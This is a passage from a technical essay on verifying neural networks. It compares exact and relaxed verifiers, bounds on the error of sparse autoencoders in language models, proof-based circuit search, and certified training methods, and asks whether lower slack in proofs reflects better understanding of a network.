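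A complete verifier can close the bracket entirely on a small network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If the neuron's sum z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, these inequalities force y = z, and when a = 0, they force y = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation. If both versions use the same ranges l and u, any difference between the exact answer and the relaxed one is therefore slack from relaxing a.

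Tjeng and colleagues used this method to find, for the first time, the exact error of a digit classifier under attack. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the solver found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. It took about 3.5 seconds per image.

Salman and colleagues ran the same solver on four digit classifiers whose training had made them easy to verify. The table shows the share of test images that neither an attack nor a fast linear bound could settle, and what the exact solver found for them.

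| Largest change per pixel | Left open | Real errors | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.93% | 1.06% | 3.87% |
| 0.2 | 7.82% | 2.48% | 5.34% |
| 0.3 | 9.56% | 2.56% | 7.00% |
| 0.4 | 6.04% | 1.32% | 4.72% |

Roughly two thirds to four fifths of the open cases are slack, and the rest are real failures.

A better proof shifts these proportions. For changes of up to 0.3, the best triangle bound left only 2.88% of all images unproven, but most of those were real errors (2.56% of all images). As a verifier removes more slack, it becomes riskier to assume that the cases it still can't prove are harmless.

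A complete verifier with a time limit can leave cases undecided, just as an incomplete one can. On a normally trained classifier with input changes of up to 0.05, about 41% of the test images were still undecided after an hour each.

### Checking the verifier's own counterexample

When a relaxation fails to prove a property, it usually also provides an input at which its bound violates that property. Running the real network on that input takes very little time. The error is real if the network also violates the property there, and otherwise the counterexample is called spurious.

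For example, the first section used the network ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation's upper bound peaks at 1.5 when x = 0, where the real output is 1. If we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.9, x = 0 is a genuine counterexample. If the limit is 1.2, x = 0 is still the relaxation's candidate counterexample, but it is spurious because the real output is within the limit.

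A spurious counterexample also helps locate the slack. At x = 0, the relaxation allows ReLU(2x + 1) to be 1.5 when its true value is 1, whereas its value for ReLU(2x) is correct. This suggests splitting the inputs at x = −0.5, where ReLU(2x + 1) switches on. Below that point, both neurons output 0. Above it, ReLU(2x + 1) is exactly 2x + 1 and ReLU(2x) is at least 2x, so the difference is at most 1, and a single split is enough to prove the limit of 1.2.

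Programs can repeat these steps automatically, a method known as counterexample-guided refinement. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) describes it for an upper limit on a network's output. The verifier works on a simplified network whose output is never lower than the original's, so a limit proved for the simplified network also holds for the original. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) builds the simplified network by merging neurons. When a counterexample is spurious, the program runs both networks on it, looks for a neuron whose value differs greatly from that of the merged neuron that replaced it, and separates that neuron out again. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that the program repeats this with each refined network until it finds a proof or a genuine counterexample.

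A failed attack on the real network can't guide this process, because it provides neither a counterexample nor a guarantee. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead uses the linear function that the verifier has already calculated as a lower bound on the safety margin. Over a box of inputs, this function is lowest at a corner, which the program finds by setting each input to the low end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the high end if it is negative.

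A spurious counterexample shows only that the bound is loose at that input, and another input may still break the property. Different refinements can remove the same counterexample, so the method does not always trace the slack to a single neuron.

### A bracket for sparse autoencoders

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff used two-sided brackets to check sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They studied GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each layer, they proceeded as follows:

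1. They took 1,000 sentences, chose a word with several meanings in each, and reworded the text before it. The mildest rewording replaced one word with a synonym, the medium level replaced every content word, and at the strongest level a language model rephrased the sentence.
2. They recorded the layer's activity at the chosen word for every version and drew the smallest box that contained all the recordings.
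3. For the lower end of the bracket, an attack searched the box for the largest difference in any coordinate between the original and its replacement. It ran for 200 steps from each of four starting points.
4. For the upper end, a verifier passed the entire box through both and bounded the difference, a technique called reachability analysis. They searched for the smallest limit that the verifier could prove.

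Each sparse autoencoder's output was compared with its input, and each transcoder's output with that of the MLP it replaces. The verifier represents a set of possible values as a centre plus line segments that can each be scaled and flipped. It replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line and an interval that covers the line's error.

The attacks alone showed how easily the features change. In GPT-2's least stable layer, changing a single word could leave just eight or nine of the sparse autoencoder's 20 strongest features still in the top 20, an overlap of 0.27 (the number of features shared by the before and after lists, divided by the number that appear in either). Full rephrasing left about two, an overlap of 0.05.

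The brackets apply to one layer at a time. A set that starts at the model's input usually becomes too loose after several layers. Ladner and Althoff therefore propose proving each block separately and checking that its possible outputs fit inside the box for the next block. The outputs do not fit yet, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box is about five times too small. As with the attack on the word "culture" in the first section, an error found inside a box may not occur with real text.

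### Do later layers really get worse?

Both the certified bounds and the errors found by attack rise in GPT-2's later layers, so Ladner and Althoff argue that the rise is not an artefact of the verifier. The certified bound at layer 1 is typically below 1, so an attack that finds an error above 1 in a later layer proves that the error is larger there than at layer 1, and the increase cannot be entirely slack.

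Slack may grow as well. The study's results for layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B show how slack and real error can rise together. The sparse autoencoder there has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 strongest for any input. As the rewording gets stronger and the box grows, the verifier can prove that fewer features are always on or always off.

| Rewording | Undecided features | Median error found by attack | Median certified bound | Ratio |
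|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 | 4 |
| All content words | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 | 7 |
| Whole sentence | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 | 10 |

From the mildest rewording to the strongest, the error found by attacks grew about 3.4-fold, while the certified bound grew 8.6-fold. Unless the attacks missed much more of the error at the stronger levels, the bound overstated how much the true error grew. It could also overstate how much error grows from layer to layer.

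Even a real increase in error doesn't necessarily mean that later layers are harder to explain. The study measures error in absolute units, so if a later layer's activity is ten times as large, an equally good replacement makes errors ten times as large. The boxes also differ between layers. At layer 6 of GPT-2, widening a box from 0.01 to 0.1 in every direction raised the median certified bound from 11 to 320. The increase would show that later layers are harder to explain only if the error grew relative to both the layer's activity and the size of its box.

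The brackets for Llama, Gemma and Qwen are wider than those for GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to slack, because these models' sparse autoencoders use functions that are harder to enclose. In Gemma's, for example, a feature outputs 0 until its input passes a threshold and then jumps. These jumps also weaken attacks that follow slopes, because the slope just below the threshold is zero even when a small step would switch the feature on. Part of the wider gap could therefore be real error that the attacks missed, as with the defences that relied on useless slopes. An attack that tries steps across the threshold would help to test this.

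When the verifier failed to prove a limit, the search moved on to a larger one, whether the verifier had run out of time or found a counterexample. A genuine counterexample proves that the true error exceeds the limit, so recording the ones already found could have raised the lower end of the bracket without extra computation.

### Training a better replacement

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6. In one version, they added inputs found by attack to the training data. In another, called set-based training, they penalised the size of the set of differences that the verifier computes. Set-based training lowered the median certified bound by about 90%, to roughly 50.

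Some of the improvement is real, because the retrained versions were also harder to attack, but some probably comes from easier proofs. The average number of features active on the original sentence fell from 74 to 14, and the number that could be active anywhere in the box fell from 8,433 to 5,569, so the verifier had fewer unstable neurons to approximate.

The next table gives the median certified bound when every box extends equally far in all directions.

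| Distance from centre to side | Original | Trained on attacks | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

In the smallest boxes, which hardly extend beyond the original sentence, retraining made the bound almost three times as large. Ladner and Althoff suggest that this reflects the familiar trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness. The figures in the last row partly reflect the search method, which starts with a limit of 100 and doubles it after each failure, reaching 51,200 after nine doublings.

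The features remained unstable. Of the 20 strongest on the original sentence, the verifier could prove for only two or three that they stay among the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute this to the language model, since the retrained sparse autoencoder follows it more closely. They also found that 21% of the mildest rewordings changed the model's next-word prediction.

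That figure is good evidence that the model is fragile, but the two or three features are only a lower limit, which may also have slack. To prove that a feature stays in the top 20, the test compares its lowest possible value with the highest possible values of all the others, even if these occur at different inputs. Suppose one feature equals x + 0.5 and another equals x, for x between −1 and 1. The first is always stronger, but its lowest value is −0.5 and the second's highest is 1, so the test can't rule out that the second overtakes it.

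### Does a large difference mean too few features?

Ladner and Althoff suggest that if the difference stays large despite training, the replacement has too few features. They cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

For a sparse autoencoder, though, the function to approximate is very simple, because the output should equal the input. Give each coordinate x its own feature and add a constant B large enough to keep the feature always on. Then

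ReLU(x + B) − B = x,

and the error is exactly zero. A verifier needs no relaxation for a neuron that is always on, so the certified bound is zero too. GPT-2's activity has 768 coordinates, which means that 768 features are enough. The sparse autoencoder at layer 6 has 24,576, or 32 times as many, so it has more than enough features to copy its input.

A sparse autoencoder that merely copies its input explains nothing, because every feature is always active. With a strict limit on how many features can be active at once, a wider autoencoder may well be more accurate. But the retraining included no explicit penalty for using many features, so copying the input exactly was the best possible solution, and training did not find it. At least in this experiment, the remaining difference is better evidence about training than about the number of features.

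The suggestion is more plausible for transcoders, which have to imitate a complicated function. To test it, researchers could train versions of several widths with the same limit on active features and see whether both ends of the bracket fall. The study provides only a rough comparison, between Qwen's sparse autoencoder and Llama's. Qwen's has half as many features, keeps the same number active, and is about ten times less faithful, but the language models also differ, so the number of features may not be the cause.

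### When a circuit search cannot get an answer

Searching for a circuit by proof raises the same problem repeatedly. Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and consider its components one at a time. They remove a component only if the verifier α,β-CROWN proves that, without it, the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's for every input in the region. Each check has a limit of 45 seconds, and the component stays if the verifier runs out of time.

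Under this rule, slack can make a circuit larger than necessary but can't make it unfaithful. For the digit classifier, the proved circuits had 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6 for circuits chosen by sampling. As Hadad and colleagues widened the region tenfold, the average number of neurons found only in the proved circuits rose from 2.6 to 16.1, almost half of the network. They describe these extra components as essential for certification, but a component can be needed for a 45-second proof even if the behaviour doesn't depend on it.

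Some extra components must be necessary, because none of the sampled circuits that the verifier could judge stayed faithful throughout the widest region. The search order can also leave unnecessary ones, even with a perfect verifier. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

Removing the two identical neurons together leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so a search that tests one component at a time keeps both.

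The size of the smallest faithful circuit can also be bounded above and below. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each such group. The size of the smallest set that does so is therefore a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on the digit classifier, the circuit found by the one-at-a-time search matched this limit, so no smaller faithful circuit exists. The argument requires a real counterexample for each group. If a group counts only because the verifier ran out of time, the limit may be too high.

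Cases the verifier did not settle also affect how the final circuits are scored. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues tested whether circuits stay faithful when the missing components take any values that nearby inputs could give them. For a classifier of small colour photographs, they reported that 46.4% of the circuits found by setting missing components to zero passed, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Including those cases would put the pass rate between about 32%, if all of them failed, and about 63%, if all of them passed.

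## Training networks so that the slack shrinks

Researchers can also reduce slack by changing the network instead of the proof. In certified training, they include the verifier's bound in the training loss, so the network learns weights for which the verifier can prove tighter bounds. This reduces the slack without anyone learning how the network works.

### Putting the bound into the loss

A classifier gives each category a score and picks the highest. Let mᵢ be the margin by which the right category's score exceeds the score of wrong category i. The usual training loss for one image is

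ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

which is small when every margin is large.

To make the classifier robust, we would like to minimise the highest value this loss can take under any allowed change to the image. Computing that value is as hard as exact verification, so researchers approximate it from below or above. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack. Certified training uses margins pᵢ that a verifier has proved to be lower limits for every allowed change. The true worst case lies between the two:

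loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ ln(1 + Σ exp(−pᵢ)).

The interval version gets these margins from interval bound propagation, starting from a box centred on the image that extends a distance ε in every direction. Suppose the box entering a layer has centre c and half-widths r. If the layer has weights W and constants b, the box leaving it has

centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. If the last layer outputs the margins, pᵢ is the centre of the i-th range minus its half-width.

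Training on this loss from the start is unstable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the usual remedy, which is to minimise

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (interval loss),

and to lower κ from 1 towards 0 while ε grows to its final size.

### Weights that do not cancel

Because the half-widths depend on |W|, the interval loss penalises cancellation. Suppose one linear network computes 3x − 2x and another computes 0.5x + 0.5x. Both output x, so changing x by ε changes either output by ε. The interval calculation gives a half-width of 5ε for the first network and ε for the second. Both have the same ordinary loss, but the second has a lower interval loss.

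For two linear layers, the true half-widths are |W₂W₁|r and the interval half-widths are |W₂||W₁|r. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) define tightness as the ratio of the true half-width to the interval half-width. It is 0.2 for 3x − 2x and 1 when the interval bound is exact. They prove that the bounds are exact only if, for each input and output, every path through the hidden neurons pushes the output in the same direction.

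This condition greatly limits what a network can compute. If none of the weights is zero, two layers that satisfy it cannot output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the network has 100 overall effects of an input on an output, but we can freely choose the signs of only 19.

Random weights are far from satisfying the condition. With 500 hidden neurons, the tightness of two random linear layers is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. As with the leftovers in the attention scores, this is because the bound ignores the cancellation between random signs.

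For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measured tightness under changes too small to switch any neuron on or off. The table shows results for a four-layer classifier of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 2/255 per colour value during training. (Some of the accuracies come from earlier work.)

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not given |
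| Against attacks, with a weak interval penalty | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| Interval loss on small boxes (SABR) | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Interval loss on the whole box | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Interval bounds are about 1,000 times too wide for the first network but only about 1.25 times too wide for the last, whose ordinary accuracy is 18 points lower. For changes of up to 8/255, training with the interval loss raises tightness to 0.977 but gives an accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 69.3% for training against attacks.

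The network with the highest certified accuracy in the table has interval bounds about 30 times too wide. The verifier used after training is much stronger than intervals, so the interval bounds don't have to be close to exact. Recent training methods therefore use intervals sparingly. SABR, for example, uses an attack to find a harmful input and applies the interval loss only to a small box around it. This loss can miss the worst case, but the final guarantee remains valid because it comes from the verifier.

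### The paradox of certified training

Crude bounds greatly reduce accuracy, which suggests that training with tighter bounds should work better. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They first measured how tight several relaxations were on one normally trained network, by plotting the share of images certified against the size of the perturbation and taking the area under the curve. They then trained a new network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

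| Relaxation | Tightness on a fixed network (area) | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave the best result, and the two tightest relaxations gave the worst. Across six combinations of dataset and network, a tighter relaxation beat intervals only once, by 0.7 points.

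The worse results from training with the tighter relaxation, hBox, must come from how training searches for weights, not from there being fewer good networks to find. hBox uses exact relations for weighted sums and intervals only for unstable neurons, so it certifies every image that intervals certify. The best possible weights for intervals would therefore score at least as well with hBox, and a perfect training algorithm would never do worse with hBox than with intervals.

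### Jumps and bad local optima

Jovanović and colleagues identified two properties that make the search harder. The first is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in a weight can make the bound jump. CROWN bounds an unstable neuron from below with either the line 0 or the line z, depending on whether the range of z extends further below zero or above it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* with the network

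ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1,

where w is a weight to be learned. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is exactly 1. If w is 0 or less, CROWN uses the line 0 and gets the right answer. If w is positive, it uses the line z and gets a lower bound of only w.

Suppose we train the network to raise this bound, starting from w = 0.1, where the bound is 0.1. The gradient points towards larger w, so the bound improves slowly until w reaches 1. Lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1 immediately, but the gradient does not reflect this. Intervals give the correct bound of 1 throughout.

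The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we move the first layer's weights along a straight line, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN's upper line has slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the final CROWN bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

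Every tighter relaxation in the table has at least one of these problems. hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is highly sensitive, and the two versions of CROWN have both problems. Jovanović and colleagues also designed new relaxations to avoid the problems, but fixing one property often worsened another, and none of the new relaxations beat intervals.

In a more controlled experiment, they deliberately loosened interval bounds. Widening every range by 1 on each side before each ReLU lowered certified robustness on the digits to 80.0%. They then widened the ranges by amounts between 0 and 1 that jumped as the weights changed. Certified robustness was 81.8% with few jumps but 57.0% with very frequent jumps, although the bounds were about equally loose. The bounds also became steeper between jumps, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of discontinuity, but it shows that looseness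 alone can't explain the results.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optimum traps cause the paradox, removing them should let tight relaxations win. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, with its average under small random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + ξ), where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

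Averaging the loss over random changes to the weights turns a jump into a slope and can erase shallow local optima, though too much noise also erases the good ones. The average can't be computed exactly, so the experiments used two approximations. One evaluates the loss at 128 pairs of opposite random changes and moves the weights in the directions that lower it. The other averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly changed sets of weights, which only doubles the computation.

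The next table gives certified accuracy on handwritten digits for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Balauca and colleagues used the same strong verifier on every network, so the differences come from training.

| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradient | Smoothing by sampled losses | Smoothing by averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
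| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, methods with tighter bounds perform better. This reversal is partly due to intervals getting worse, but smoothed CROWN also beats the best result without smoothing. The averaged-gradient column is the cleaner test because it uses the same training settings as the ordinary gradient, whereas the sampled-loss runs started from a network already trained against attacks.

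The advantage also held for larger networks when the allowed changes were small. On a five-layer classifier of colour photographs with changes of up to 2/255, smoothed CROWN reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for a leading interval-based method.

Smoothing did not resolve the paradox for large changes. At 8/255, sampling-based smoothing lowered CROWN's certified accuracy from 22.97% to 22.19%, while intervals with the ordinary gradient reached 25.72%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large changes require the stronger constraint that intervals place on the weights. They also acknowledge that discontinuity and sensitivity may not be the only causes, so their account is incomplete for large changes, though well supported for small ones.

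### How close proof has come to attack

Most work on certified training reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report the highest certified accuracies among the ReLU networks they compare. They train a "teacher" network against attacks, then train a "student" with the same architecture to match the teacher's outputs even when the student's inputs are under attack. They also add the interval loss to the student's training. They verify the networks with α,β-CROWN.

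| Network | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The students' certified accuracy is only 3.3 points below their accuracy under attack at 2/255 and less than one point below it at 8/255. It is 7.3 and 6.2 points below the teachers' accuracy under attack, respectively. The students also lose 9.5 and 19.9 points of ordinary accuracy.

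Other methods give up less ordinary accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, makes the student imitate the teacher's internal activity instead of its outputs, and one such network reached 81.55% ordinary and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues got 81.96% and 64.11% just by tuning SABR more thoroughly. The best certified accuracy in CTBench, a 2025 benchmark of training methods, was 64.41%, with 78.82% ordinary accuracy. (The classifier in the first section with a certified accuracy of 66.04% came from the 2026 verification competition and is not part of these comparisons.)

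Progress at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35% with the plain interval loss, half a percentage point below the student networks of Melis and colleagues. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the reported accuracies.

The gap is much larger between the best networks of each kind. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a network trained against attacks that keeps 70.69% accuracy at 8/255, about twice the best certified figure for a ReLU network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places this network only fifth in the public ranking. The network is much larger than the students, so requiring a proof does not explain all of the difference of about 35 points.

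SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, does better than the students at 8/255, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% ordinary accuracy. Its design guarantees that no score changes by more than ε when every input changes by at most ε. If the highest score leads by more than 2ε, no allowed change can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls networks with a known limit of this kind certifiable by design, since one run is enough for the proof. The proof works for any weights that obey the limit, so it doesn't require knowing what the network has learned.

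### Slack belongs to a network and a method together

De Palma provides the most direct evidence that slack is a poor measure of understanding. He ran the same verifier for up to 600 seconds per image on teacher and student networks with the same architecture. At 2/255, the teacher was right on 73.26% of the test images under attack and the student on 70.71%. On the first 500 images, the verifier certified 1.2% for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. Nearly all of the teacher's gap is therefore slack, unless the attacks missed harmful changes on most of the images.

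The student has far less slack than the teacher because the training procedure changed its weights to suit a class of proofs. Nobody studied the mechanism of either network, so the difference in slack does not reflect a difference in how well people understand them.

The slack depends on the verifier as much as on the network, and two verification methods can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. For x between −1 and 1, the table compares the slack in the upper bounds on the outputs of the absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a half-size version of the two identical neurons, 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x).

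| Network | Intervals | Triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | 0 |
| Identical neurons, half size | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Interval bounds have less slack on the identical neurons than on the absolute-value network, while the reverse is true for the triangle relaxation. We understand both networks completely, so neither ranking reflects how well we understand them.

Slack can still help compare two explanations of the same network under the same method and proof budget, as in the work on group operations. It is much less informative when researchers change the network or its replacement, whether by penalising interactions between crosscoder features, training a sparse autoencoder with a verifier, or suppressing noise with extra training. The lower slack then applies to the changed network or replacement, which people may understand no better than the original.

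### Is a provable network a simpler one?

One could object that the student's low slack reflects a real property of the student. An interval proof takes little more computation than running the network, so when it gives a nearly exact bound for an image, it is a short, tight proof for that image. No one has found such a proof for the teacher. In the terms used earlier, certified training has lowered the unavoidable slack for a small budget. If Gross is right that short proofs require understanding, such a network should also be easier to understand.

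Some evidence supports this. When interval bounds are exact for a linear network, each input pushes a given output in the same direction along every path, so any one path shows the direction of its effect. Non-negative weights guarantee this, and Mao and colleagues cite work from 2014 that imposed such weights to make networks understandable. They also report that only about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and perturbations researchers usually study, so the network is almost a single linear function around any one image. The penalty on crosscoder interactions also changed both the bound and how the features work.

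But a network can be nearly linear around every image without having a simple mechanism, because it may use a different linear function for each, with no short description that covers them all. The proofs in certified training concern one image at a time, while Gross and colleagues want a short proof for all inputs.

Part of the simplicity may also come from computing less. A classifier that gives every image the same answer has exact bounds and an obvious mechanism, but it is useless. The students' loss of ordinary accuracy suggests that certified training moves networks somewhat toward this extreme. A fair test of whether certified training produces simpler mechanisms would have to compare networks with similar accuracy.

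Interval training can even discourage representations that people would consider simple. Suppose images with thousands of pixels vary in only 50 independent ways. A linear network could compress each image to 50 numbers and reconstruct it perfectly. Mao and colleagues proved that, if those 50 directions are random, interval bounds on the reconstructed pixels are on average about 32 times as wide as the original box. Copying every pixel would keep the bounds exact. The interval loss therefore favours copying over compression, just as a sparse autoencoder can get a zero error bound by copying its input.

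The best certified networks also weaken the link between easy proofs and simple mechanisms. Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generally require high tightness. The methods with the highest certified accuracy rely on branch and bound to prove what interval bounds cannot, and a long list of splits explains little about a mechanism.

These experiments measure accuracy and bounds, so they do not directly test whether people find certified networks easier to explain. Researchers could test this on the largest-number task by training some networks with the ordinary loss and others with an interval loss, selecting pairs with equal accuracy, and asking people to explain each network without knowing which loss it was trained with. If the explanations of the interval-trained networks were shorter and equally faithful, and gave tighter bounds over all lists, certified training would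 have simplified the mechanism as well as the proof.
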